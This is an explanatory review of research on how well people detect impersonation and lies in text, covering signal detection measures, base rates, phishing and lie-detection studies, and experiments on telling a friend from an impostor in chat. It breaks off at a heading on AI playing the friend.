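# How Well People Detect Impersonation in Text, and What It Means for AI Fraud

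## What counts as impersonation in text, and how is detection measured?

Impersonation in text means posing, through writing alone, as a person, an organisation or a kind of person that one is not. It can happen in email, text messages, dating apps, comment threads or chat windows. Many frauds depend on it. A thief writes as the victim's bank, a relative in trouble or an admirer who does not exist, and the victim pays because the identity seems real. Psychologists, security researchers and computer scientists have all measured how often people notice, largely in separate literatures that use different terms. Their results matter more now that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes and converses in ordinary language, can keep up a false identity at very little cost.

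### What text takes away and what it leaves

*Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Judith Donath's study of Usenet discussion boards in the mid-1990s, describes the norm in the physical world as one body, one identity. Someone met in person has a face, a voice and a location, and their body links everything they say and do to one person. Text doesn't have this link, so one person can write under many identities, and several people, or a program, can write as a single person.

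Readers can still judge who is writing by wording, timing, knowledge of a shared past, and account details such as the address and earlier posts. When a self-described college junior asked a Usenet motorcycle group whether a very powerful bike would suit a beginner, several readers noticed that he was writing from a commercial address, not a university one, and decided he was baiting them. The introduction to another list warned newcomers about a notorious poster they could recognise by his favourite words, whatever name he used.

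A cue's usefulness depends on how hard it is to fake. Donath borrowed a distinction from biology between assessment signals, which require the sender to have the trait (a stag needs strength to carry heavy antlers), and conventional signals, which anyone can send (a T-shirt with "Powerlifter" on it). A cue can change from one kind to the other. The sender's name on a Usenet post was fairly reliable while the software filled it in automatically, but much less so once newer programs let users type in whatever they liked. Fluent, attentive prose may be changing in the same way. Zhu and Molnar (2025) argue in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that generative AI weakens writing as a signal of the writer's character because it removes most of the effort. Shared knowledge probably remains more reliable, although a stranger who has broken into an account can read the old messages in it.

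### Kinds of impersonation

Donath used the word "impersonation" only for posing as one particular individual. A clearer term for this narrower act is identity assumption, which means taking over a real person's identity in a conversation, for example by writing to their friends from their account. This took little skill on Usenet, where forgers often just signed the target's name without copying the target's style or faking the header, and a surprising number of readers believed them. Phishing applies the same idea to organisations: phishers pose as a bank or an employer to get a password or a payment.

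Other impersonators invent someone. Catfishing means forming an online relationship under an invented or stolen identity. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fake investment. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose owner hides that it is theirs, and a social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Donath also described category deception, a false claim to be a certain type of person. One poster who claimed to be an eighth-grade girl turned out to be a male university student.

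In *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, the philosopher Keith Harris (2023) uses the term "fake persons" for trolls and bots that operate under fabricated human identities. He excludes writers whose pseudonyms are not presented as real people's names, so using a pen name is not in itself impersonation. By the same reasoning, a clearly labeled company chatbot is not impersonating anyone.

### Four questions that studies mix up

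Suppose a message arrives under the name of a niece, Maya, asking for £400 to get her car out of a garage. Her aunt might ask whether a human wrote it, whether Maya sent it, whether the car really is in the garage, and whether someone is trying to cheat her. Call these the human question, the identity question, the truth question and the fraud question. Depending on who is behind the message, the answers come apart:

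| Who is behind the message | Human? | Maya? | True? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, typing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maya, pasting in a chatbot's draft | Sender yes, wording no | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stranger typing from her account | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger's program | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maya, who has no car and wants the money | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

It is now common for an honest niece to write with a chatbot. In November 2024, 45.7% of the 647 Americans in Zhu and Molnar's experiment said they had used generative AI in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. An aunt who treats machine-like wording as evidence of theft will accuse many honest people and trust a stranger who types his own messages. In the last row, even a perfect identity check would not protect her money.

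Experiments usually ask people one of the four questions, and readers can easily mistake the result for an answer to another. In one scenario from *RealityTest* (2026), a "Charlie" from a well-known children's charity texts from an unknown number to suggest a monthly donation, and participants write what they would say next to find out whether they are talking to a human or an AI. A correct answer would not show whether Charlie works for the charity. Sometimes an experiment combines two questions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments, including one in which consumers compared genuine restaurant reviews with fake reviews written by AI, so that authorship and honesty varied together. Participants scored 53.2%, but even a high score would not have shown whether they had noticed AI authorship or dishonesty, since people also write fake reviews and a real diner may ask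 a chatbot to phrase a real opinion.

Impersonation in the strict sense concerns whether the writer is who they claim to be. Whether the writer is human or an AI matters only when the writer claims to be human or lets the reader assume it.

### Hits, false alarms and leanings

Whichever question researchers choose, the basic test is much the same. Judges see some genuine items and some fakes, and give a verdict on each. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which can hide a bias toward one answer. Grace McKenzie, a doctoral researcher writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reported that people judging social media profiles averaged about 50%, no better than random guessing. They were right about 79–86% of the real profiles but only 13–54% of the fakes, because they mostly answered "real".

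Detection is better measured with two rates than with one, because neither means much without the other. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that the judge calls fake. In the experiment behind *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), up to 66% of the people who had shared an online discussion with an AI said afterwards that they thought an AI had taken part, but so did 61% of those in all-human discussions, so the 66% alone would make detection look better than it was.

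Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists worked out in the early 1950s, turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of leaning. Imagine that each message gives the reader some amount of suspicion. Fakes give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so a clumsy genuine message can feel worse than a polished fake. The reader sets a threshold and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and the bias c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, has the standard formulas:

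$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero is guessing. A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to answer "fake", and a negative c means that the judge is quick to. (It is worth checking which way round a given study has the sign. The entry on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has it one way in the text and the other way in its tables.)

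A suspicious judge might flag 70% of the fakes and 40% of the genuine messages, while a trusting judge might flag 40% of the fakes and 15% of the genuine messages.

- Suspicious: d' = 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78, and c = −½(0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14.
- Trusting: d' = −0.253 − (−1.036) = 0.78, and c = −½(−0.253 − 1.036) = +0.64.

The two judges separate fakes from genuine messages equally well and differ only in where they put the threshold. Comparing only hit rates (70% against 40%) would make the suspicious judge seem far more perceptive, while comparing only false alarms would suggest the opposite. On a test in which half the items are fake, their accuracies are close, at 65% and 62.5%, but that is partly luck. In the encyclopedia's example, two people with the same d' of 2.0 score 84% and 74%.

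The distinction between skill (d') and bias (c) matters most when researchers try to improve people's detection. A course that only made everyone more suspicious would raise the hit rate and could be mistaken for a success. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study with images, training raised d' by 0.36 while c hardly changed, as expected from a real gain in skill.

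The formula breaks down when a judge catches every fake or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often enough in short tests that researchers apply a standard correction. The usual version also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can avoid the threshold problem by showing judges a genuine item and a fake side by side and asking which is the fake. Judges then have no threshold to set, so percent correct is a fair score.

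### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Neither d' nor c depends on how common fakes are. The value of a warning does. The base rate is the share of all messages or accounts that are fake, and precision is the share of flagged cases that really are fake. With b for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

If the two judges each see 10,000 messages, of which 100 are fake, the suspicious judge catches 70 fakes and wrongly flags 3,960 genuine messages. Only 70 of that judge's 4,030 flags are correct, a precision of 1.7%. The trusting judge catches 40 fakes and wrongly flags 1,485 genuine messages, for a precision of 2.6%. Accuracy is almost useless when fakes are this rare, because someone who never flags anything scores 99%, while the suspicious judge scores 60% and the trusting one 85%.

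These two are inventions, and fairly poor judges. For a real pair of rates there is *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), in which 30 people each sorted 146 emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones, which works out at a d' of about 1.9. Here is the precision of all three at different base rates:

| Share of messages that are fake | Suspicious judge | Trusting judge | The email sorters |
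|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 73% | 87% |
| 5% | 8% | 12% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

The overall accuracy in that study implies that a little under half of the emails were phishing, so its conditions were close to those in the top row. Hardly anyone's inbox contains that much phishing. The 1% figure is an illustration, and the true rate varies a great deal by channel. In 2023, Meta estimated that 4–5% of Facebook accounts were fake.

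A flag multiplies the odds that a message is fake by H/F, which is 1.75 for the suspicious judge and 2.7 for the trusting one. At a 1% base rate the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag is more likely right than wrong only if H/F exceeds 99. A judge who catches 70% of fakes would have to flag no more than about 0.7% of genuine messages, which requires a d' of about 3.

Flags can still be useful. The trusting judge misses 60 of the 100 fakes and the suspicious one misses 30, but which does better in practice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A few thousand false alarms spread over many people may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to confirm an identity or a payment outside the conversation, such as by calling a known number. They probably aren't if a flag leads to an accusation or a blocked account.

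### From the laboratory to the inbox

All of these numbers come from judges who know there may be a fake. Detection is prompted when someone has warned people of that possibility, and unprompted when nobody has. Most fraud victims get no warning. Timothy Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that even after a warning, people believe more often than they doubt, a tendency known as truth bias. Without a warning, according to Levine's truth-default theory, people don't consider whether someone is being honest unless something triggers doubt.

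People can be much better at detecting AI when they know it might be involved. Ramos reports a small text-chat experiment with 21 women, in which those who knew that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Zhu and Molnar had people read an email written by ChatGPT. Readers who were told nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as readers who were told that the sender wrote every line. Ratings were lower when readers were told that AI might be involved.

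Warning people about phishing can change d', their ability to tell phishing from real emails, and not only their threshold for flagging a message. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails, and only half of them knew that phishing was the subject. The informed half discriminated better, showed no extra bias towards "phishing", and took longer over each decision. A prompted study may therefore overstate the skill of people who are simply getting through their mail.

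The hit rate also seems to fall when attacks are rare, which makes the bottom row of the table optimistic. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails in a simulated clerical job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, when there were only three in the session. Sawyer and Hancock inferred that better spam filters make people worse at catching the attacks that get through, because those attacks become rarer.

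Canfield and colleagues, in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when evaluating a message than when responding to it. Researchers therefore cannot use people's judgments of whether a message is phishing as a substitute for records of who clicks.

But some of the error makes people look worse at detection than they are. The mail in a simulated office job has nothing to do with the participant's own life, whereas Maya's aunt knows whether Maya drives and can call her.

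## How well do people detect lies written by strangers?

Maya's aunt can compare a message with what she knows about her niece. A reader who hears from a stranger has little besides the message, and psychologists have mostly studied people in that position. Their experiments usually test the truth question (is this person being honest?) and not the identity question (is this person who they claim to be?). But impersonators lie about who they are, so research on lie detection is still relevant, and that research is extensive and very consistent.

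### Slightly better than a coin

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, about 40 people watched 16 strangers speak for just under a minute each, half of them lying, and decided who was honest. The judges had no training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies.

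Bond and DePaulo put the average d' at 0.24, and the two rates imply a c of about +0.17, so people were mildly reluctant to answer "lie". The 30 people who sorted emails in the NEST-Phish study had a d' of about 1.9. They probably did better because a phishing email has more to inspect, such as a sender's address and a link that can look wrong. A stranger's story about a bad week often contains nothing a listener can check.

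Average accuracy varies little from study to study. Among 292 groups of judges, accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and the extreme scores came from studies with few judgments, where chance affects results most. Professionals who deal with liars, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than other people in the 19 studies that gave both the same messages. Software isn't clearly better. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), an older Google model judging people's statements was right at most 57.7% of the time.

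Groups of judges differed more in how trusting they were than in how accurate they were. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53).

### Text against sound and video

People don't seem to be much worse at detecting lies in text, even though they can't see the face or hear the voice. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, people scored 50.5% when they watched silent video, 53% when they only listened and 54% when they did both. In ten experimental comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who heard the speaker. Seeing the speaker's face apparently helps very little.

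A newer experiment had a similar result. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, recorded 14 people who each gave one true and one invented account of a bad experience. Then 246 judges read, heard or watched eight of the accounts, half of them false. Readers correctly judged 58.8% of the true accounts and 39.5% of the false ones, for an average of 49%, about the same as guessing. Listeners and viewers did about as well as readers, although Bogaard and colleagues had expected viewers to do worst.

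People who type a lie can take time, delete and start again, which they can't do in speech. Bond and DePaulo found that lies were somewhat harder to detect when the liar had time to prepare, so typed lies may be a little harder to catch than transcribed ones, though the effect was small. AI-made fakes are a different problem from lies, but the meta-analysis *As good as chance* pooled 56 papers on them and also found that people detected them at about chance.

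### Why so little shows

Lying has few reliable signs. Bogaard and colleagues cite a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues that examined 158 possible signs across 120 studies and found that nearly three quarters had no connection with lying. Words are more useful clues than gestures. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often, and methods that score statements on such features sometimes average about 70% accuracy.

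But ordinary readers mostly don't know which features to look for. Before judging anything, the participants in Bogaard's experiment said whether liars show each of 17 features of wording more often than truth-tellers, less often or equally often. Earlier research links ten of the 17 to honesty or lying. As a group, the participants were right about two of those ten, saying that liars are less coherent and less consistent. About 60% thought that liars correct themselves more, and 51% thought that liars tell their stories in a more jumbled order, but both are more common in true accounts. A reader with these beliefs will trust a smooth, orderly message and doubt an honest one that rambles, which helps liars who have time to edit.

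People may detect lies poorly because there are too few valid signs to find, rather than because they look for the wrong ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and found, for example, that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, interprets their results as favouring a lack of valid signs, because people's verdicts follow the more informative signs, whatever they say they look for, and those signs are weak. Bogaard's results fit this interpretation. Participants with more accurate beliefs rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at recognising false ones.

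Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, notes that people also generally overestimate how well they spot lies. Levine distinguishes individual signs, such as the number of details, from demeanour, the overall impression that many signs create together. Demeanour strongly affects whom people believe, but for a large minority of speakers it doesn't match whether they are telling the truth. People therefore believe smooth liars and doubt awkward honest people, including some autistic people. Different judges tend to make the same mistakes about the same person, so a second reader's impression of a doubtful message may add less than one would hope.

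### Truth-default theory

Truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them until something triggers doubt, and that this habit is good. In *Truth Default Theory*, Levine argues that communication would hardly work without it, and that it usually leads to the right answer because people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. But it leaves people open to the occasional liar.

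The theory implies that the 54% figure overstates how well people detect lies in everyday life, because it comes from judges who were prompted to look for them. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such a prompt, the detection of lies in real time approaches zero. His example of impersonation is that psychologists often use confederates, research assistants who pose as fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them. This is an observation from experience, not a measured rate, and participants have little reason to guard against a fellow student, whereas fraud victims have something to lose. Still, the participants' situation is close to that of someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger.

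Levine's theory also offers an explanation for why prompted accuracy is 54% and not 50%. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he suggests that nearly everyone catches a small share of terrible liars, while judges are only guessing about the rest. In the pooled figures, judges disbelieved 39% of truthful speakers and 48% of liars. These rates would result if about one liar in seven were obvious to everyone and judges disbelieved the other liars as often as they disbelieved truthful speakers. Other mixtures of good and bad liars would give the same average, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. If it is right, practised impersonators may be especially hard to catch, because people who lie badly probably don't last long as impersonators.

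### The Park–Levine calculation

Since people are better with truths than with lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many lies they meet. Hee Sun Park and Levine turned this into a formula. Write b for the share of messages that are lies, T for the share of truths that people believe and H for the share of lies that they catch:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-b)\,T + b\,H$$

A judge who matches Bond and DePaulo's averages gets 61% of truths (T) and 48% of lies (H) right. If 500 of 1,000 messages are lies, the judge gets 305 truths and 240 lies right, for an accuracy of 54.5%. If only 10 are lies, the judge gets about 604 truths and 5 lies right, for an accuracy of 61%. Accuracy rises by more than six points, though the judge is no more perceptive and still misses about half the lies. The next table adds how often a verdict of "lie" would be correct and what a person who believed everything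 would score.

| Share of lies | Judge's accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are correct | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | 1.2% | 99% |

The last column illustrates Levine's argument for the truth default, that believing everyone is more accurate than trying to judge when lies are rare. But the believer still misses all ten liars in the 1% row, and a single missed lie could lose the believer their savings.

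In nearly all the experiments, half the messages were lies, as in the 50% row. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) discusses this practice and reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of truth-default theory. In 2006, Levine and colleagues tested the formula by varying the share of lies and found that accuracy changed predictably and linearly with that share.

The formula assumes that T and H stay the same when b changes. Bond and DePaulo doubted that this holds outside the laboratory, since people have some idea of where lies are common and liars can choose to work where people are most trusting. In Sawyer and Hancock's office experiment, attacks were more likely to succeed when they were rare, which is another reason to think that H falls as b falls.

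### Is belief really a default?

Chris Street accepts most of the evidence but disputes that people believe others by default. In Street's "adaptive lie detector" account (ALIED), people combine information about the particular statement, such as a contradiction or a confession, with information about the situation, such as how often salespeople lie. They rely more on the situation when the information about the statement is weak. Believing strangers is then a sensible guess, because most people are honest most of the time. People who expect lies should instead lean toward disbelief, and Street cites studies in which police officers did. Street also cites experiments in which people judged statements to be lies as quickly and easily as they judged them to be true, which would be odd if disbelief meant overriding a default.

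Street also objects that truth-default theory is hard to refute. It lists several triggers for doubt but leaves the list open, so a defender can call anything that produced a "lie" verdict a trigger. Street calls the theory more descriptive than predictive.

Levine answers that experimenters have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims, and that Levine's own data have never shown a bias towards "lie". The pooled figures on professionals fall between the two positions. In Bond and DePaulo's data, professionals were more sceptical than other people but still judged 52% of the messages truthful. Neither of Levine's points really answers the objection about triggers, and Street seems to be right that a theory needs to say in advance what will make people doubt. By 2024 the disagreement had narrowed. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compared the two accounts and concluded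 that they propose very different mental processes but agree on many predictions about behaviour. Both predict that people will tend to believe a stranger's message wherever they think fakes are rare. They would differ on, for example, a dating app with a bad reputation. ALIED predicts that users who think half the profiles are fake will be wary from the first message, whereas truth-default theory predicts that the reputation will matter only if it comes to mind as a trigger.

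Researchers disagree more sharply about whether distrust makes people worse at detecting lies. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, induced distrust by having participants squint while they judged others, and trust by having them widen their eyes. The distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Levine objected that false beliefs about useless signs could reduce accuracy to chance but not far below it, and that in hundreds of results from conventional experiments people score slightly above chance and do better on truths than on lies. He argued that suspicion makes people less accurate on truths and more accurate on lies, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that distrust is an expectation of bad motives, whereas suspicion is only uncertainty about motives.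 They added that at least one sign their participants used, hand movements, does lead people to the wrong judgement. The weight of evidence favours Levine. The clips showed only nonverbal behaviour, so the result has little bearing on text.

### Posing as another age or sex

The experiments closest to impersonation test whether people notice that a chat partner has lied about who they are. In *If I tell you I'm 13 online, will you believe me?* (Drouin, Egan and colleagues, 2018), 16 students aged 19 to 38 posed as a 13-year-old girl or boy in private chats with 262 adults. The students worked from a short biography and were told to chat like a teenager. When the students stated an age and sex, 83–88% of the adults believed the age and 94–98% believed the sex. Nearly all the adults said they relied on several cues, including the stated age, the topics and the writing style.

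The impostors changed their style somewhat, using fewer long words and fewer analytic words than the adults they were chatting with. Those who used more analytic words seemed older, so readers did respond to style, but it seldom outweighed what the impostor had told them. However, the experiment included no real 13-year-olds, so it cannot measure how well the adults could tell them from impostors. The disguise may have fooled the adults, or they may have believed everyone. Drouin and colleagues also note that their results contradict a 2013 study by Lincoln and Coyle.

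Children are poor at judging who they are chatting with online. Researchers at Lancaster University set up a closed chatroom in two English secondary schools, where pupils chatted with strangers who were either other pupils or teachers posing as children. May-Chahal's *Can you spot a stranger on the net?* reports that 16% of 743 guesses about who the stranger was were correct. The rate rose from 10% among the youngest pupils to 22% in year 11 (ages 15 to 16). In 2010, The Independent reported on a Lancaster trial with 350 pupils, in which 18% correctly judged whether they were talking to an adult or a child, and about four in five mistook an adult for a teenager.

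Guessing between adult and child should give 50%, so 18% means that the pupils leaned strongly towards one answer. The Park–Levine formula gives a similar figure if most of the strangers were adults and the pupils took nearly everyone for a child. May-Chahal also reports that only 10% of 260 guesses about the stranger's sex were correct. That is so far below chance that either the teachers must have played the opposite sex very convincingly or the researchers must have counted some other answers, such as "don't know", as wrong. The article doesn't explain it. The age result is easier to believe because the pupils' reasons help explain it. They thought the stranger was their own age because the stranger worried about weight, needed lifts from other people or typed in slang. These are conventional signals in Donath's sense, which an adult who knows teenagers can copy.

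The pupils who did suspect an adult mostly pointed to the stranger's writing style rather than its subject matter. One thought there was too much text-speak and that it seemed "a bit too practised", since real teenagers mix it with ordinary language. Such exaggeration may be one of the few signs of impersonation in text.

Outside the classroom, people usually can't check who sent a message. The University of Adelaide's *Grooming related messages reach almost two thirds of children* (2026) reports that children who received such messages often believed the sender was another child, and commonly did nothing or blocked the sender. Some of those beliefs may have been correct, since the senders may have included young people.

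### Do longer conversations or better questions help?

A conversation gives the reader more evidence, and also more reason to like the other person. Eleven of the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled compared judges who talked to the possible liar with judges who only observed. The two groups were about equally good at telling lies from truths, but those who talked were more inclined to believe their partner. Bond and DePaulo suggest that they were reluctant to imply that their partner was a liar.

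Getting used to someone's manner helps a little. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker scored 56%, against 52% for those who had not. Judges also tend to give familiar speakers more benefit of the doubt. These exposures were brief, though, so they are weak evidence about the weeks of messages that precede a romance scam. More time to think about the same material doesn't seem to help much. In McKenzie's research on social media profiles for CREST, people did no better with unlimited time than under time pressure.

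People find an answer more believable when it follows a question than when the same answer is given without one, but they are no more accurate at judging whether it is true. Levine calls this the probing effect. Someone who asks a new online friend "are you really a nurse?" and gets a quick, warm reply may believe the claim more without being any better able to tell whether it is true.

Questions help when the judge can compare the answers with something already known. Street describes an experiment by Blair, Levine and Shaw in which people detected lies about a crime better once they knew facts about it, such as where it happened and what was stolen. They used those facts only when the researchers encouraged them to. In another experiment, by Charles Bond and colleagues, people who knew the motive behind a statement were almost always right. Levine advises interviewers to investigate first,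 ask for details that could turn out to be false, and then check them.

That advice assumes the reader has something to check against, but most lie-detection experiments are designed so that judges must decide on the spot, without looking anything up. In everyday life, people who describe how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. Bond and DePaulo cite a study by Park and colleagues in which people said they had discovered lies through physical evidence or another person, and that this had taken days, weeks or months. A fraud victim may already have sent the money by then.

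## Can people recognise someone they know from writing alone?

People know how their friends and relatives spell and joke, and they remember things they did together. If either protects them, impersonating someone's friend should be much harder than lying to a stranger. Only a handful of experiments have tested this, most with small groups of students. Participants' average accuracy ranged from little better than a coin toss to about 73%.

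### Noticing a change of writer

The linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod began studying this problem through police work. When police in the UK find that someone is abusing a child online, they take the child to safety, and an officer can then get authorisation to continue the conversation as the child. The abuser knows how the child writes, so the officer has to imitate that particular child's writing.

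Grant and MacLeod's *Assuming Identities Online* describes a harmless version of this task with 36 people: 12 undergraduates, 12 postgraduates in forensic linguistics and 12 trainee undercover officers. In groups of three, one person, the judge, chatted with a second by instant messenger for fifteen minutes, and at some point the third took over the second's keyboard. Judges knew this would happen and had to say when it had, how sure they were and what gave it away. The groups repeated the exercise with three levels of preparation for the impostor, who first sat facing away from the screen, then watched the other person type, and finally had about a week to study transcripts of that person's earlier chats.

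*Experimental Results*, a chapter of Grant and MacLeod's (2020) book on the project, analyses how accurate the judges were and how much preparation mattered. The accuracy scores measure how well people locate a switch they know is coming, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. The judges also may not have known their partners beforehand. The reasons they gave are more useful here. Undergraduate judges cited timing or message length in 69% of their judgments. Some of that may come from the handover itself, since a new person at the keyboard needs a moment to start.

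Impostors without linguistic training mostly copied spelling, capitals and abbreviations. The postgraduates also took notes on how their target made requests, raised subjects and dropped them. Impostors aroused suspicion fastest when they got their target's spelling wrong, but copying it correctly wasn't enough to convince people.

Even spelling is hard to copy fully. *Linguistic levels of identity assumption* (MacLeod and Grant, 2017) compared a teenage girl's chats with those of trainee officers who imitated her after reading about thirty pages of her messages. She usually typed "yh" for "yes", and the trainees noticed. But 14% of the time they typed "yeh", which she never used, and five of the seven wrote "lol", which appears nowhere in her chats. Where they didn't know her habits, they seem to have guessed from their idea of how teenagers write. After training, "lol" almost disappeared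 but "yeh" didn't.

Having the person's messages helps an impostor, though. In *Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages*, De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen (2023) asked 120 Dutch students to imagine that a friend had died in suspicious circumstances while staying with them, and to pose as her in texts from her phone to her mother or another friend. Students changed their own style most when given a few pages of her real messages to study for 15 minutes. The scenario came from cases in which police had asked the researchers whether missing people had written the last messages sent from their phones. The researchers had to warn that a good imitation would invalidate their answer.

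### Questioning a friend

In *Towards In-Band Non-Cryptographic Authentication*, Dabbour and Somayaji (2020) tested pairs of people who knew each other well, mostly students who came with a friend, a relative or a partner. One person acted as judge while their companion sat in a separate room. For ten minutes the judge received requests for a fictional payment, each sent by either the companion or the experimenter posing as the companion. The judge could chat with the sender before approving or declining. The experimenter could reread everything the companion had typed earlier in the session, and reused the companion's phrases, spellings and facts.

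Across 22 pairs, judges made the right decision 72.9% of the time. Dabbour (2019), in *Do I know you?*, the thesis behind the paper, lists the results pair by pair, and they vary enormously. Three judges made no mistakes, while two were right only about one time in five. In total they got 133 of 181 decisions right. (Dabbour ran 24 sessions and left two out of these scores because of errors in the data.)

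Dabbour and Somayaji warn that performance depended heavily on context and is unlikely to generalise. The baseline is also uncertain, because the requests weren't necessarily evenly split between genuine and fake. One couple's session had 13 genuine requests and 8 fake ones, so a judge who approved everything would have scored 62%.

Most judges questioned the sender. When one friend asked for bubble-tea money, the judge asked which city they had bought the tea in, and then which island. Others tested the sender with false details. One judge implied that the friend drank coffee, and the real friend corrected the mistake. Dabbour and Somayaji counted 155 interactions that drew on shared knowledge, such as habits, nicknames, past outings and plans, and 41 that drew on behaviour, meaning texting style, speed of reply or personality.

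### A game without personal questions

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge tries to tell a friend from an impostor. Ten groups of three students who knew each other well played three rounds each. In every round, the judge chatted in one room with two unnamed players, a particular friend and the third member of the group, who pretended to be that friend. They had up to ten minutes to discuss an invented problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited the round's prize, because a question such as what the judge had given the friend for a birthday would reveal the impostor at once.

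Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (56.7%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even judges who chose wrongly were confident, averaging 72 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 86 for those who chose correctly. In interviews, most groups mentioned the same few clues: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent and outgoing the person seemed.

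Closeness had no clear effect. The closest group got all three rounds wrong, and the next two closest got all three right. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that closeness helps the impostor as well as the judge, but this pattern could easily be luck. If everyone had tossed a coin, two or three of the ten groups would have got all three rounds right or all three wrong.

### Knowledge or style?

The two games differ in several ways, so the gap between 72.9% and 56.7% could have more than one cause. One obvious explanation is that judges could ask about shared experiences in only one of the games. If that explains the gap, shared knowledge protects people better than style does.

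| | Dabbour and Somayaji | Wellyanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | The experimenter, a stranger with the session's earlier chats | A mutual friend |
| Personal questions | Allowed | Forbidden if off the topic |
| Judge's task | Accept or reject one sender | Choose between two players |
| Decisions | 181 | 30 |
| Correct | 72.9% | 56.7% |

With only 30 rounds, the true rate in the second game could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, so the raw difference may be chance. But choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one alone, because the judge can compare them. If a judge has no leaning, and half of the single senders are impostors, the expected accuracy for a given sensitivity d' is

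$$\text{one at a time: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad \text{side by side: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A score of 72.9% on single senders gives a d' of about 1.2. With that sensitivity, judges in the side-by-side game should have been right about 81% of the time, well outside the plausible range. Their 56.7% works out at a d' of 0.24, the same as the average that Bond and DePaulo found for strangers' lies. So the judges who could ask personal questions probably were better at telling friend from impostor.

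The rule on questions may not explain the difference. A mutual friend knows the same stories as the judge and has read the target's messages for years, whereas the experimenter had only a few minutes of chat to copy. Dabbour and Somayaji consider long-term partners and relatives among the best-equipped impostors. Neither team ran a fair test, in which the same pairs would face the same impostor with and without personal questions.

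The count of 155 against 41 doesn't settle the question either. It records what people did in the chat but doesn't show what worked, and a judge can notice style without typing anything about it. When Dabbour interviewed 24 judges afterwards, 13 said they had recognised how their partner talked or texted and 12 mentioned personality, while 10 mentioned past or planned events and 8 mentioned personal facts. One judge, who had known their partner for at least six years, got all eight decisions right in a conversation full of in-jokes and private slang. The experimenter impersonated the partner using the pair's own words but could not make them sound right, and the judge asked a question about movies and then declined without waiting for the answer.

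There is therefore good evidence that shared knowledge helps defend against a stranger who knows little. The evidence that it protects better than writing style does is weaker. The best test of that comparison comes from experiments with AI, in which researchers could control how much the impostor knew.

### When an AI plays the friend

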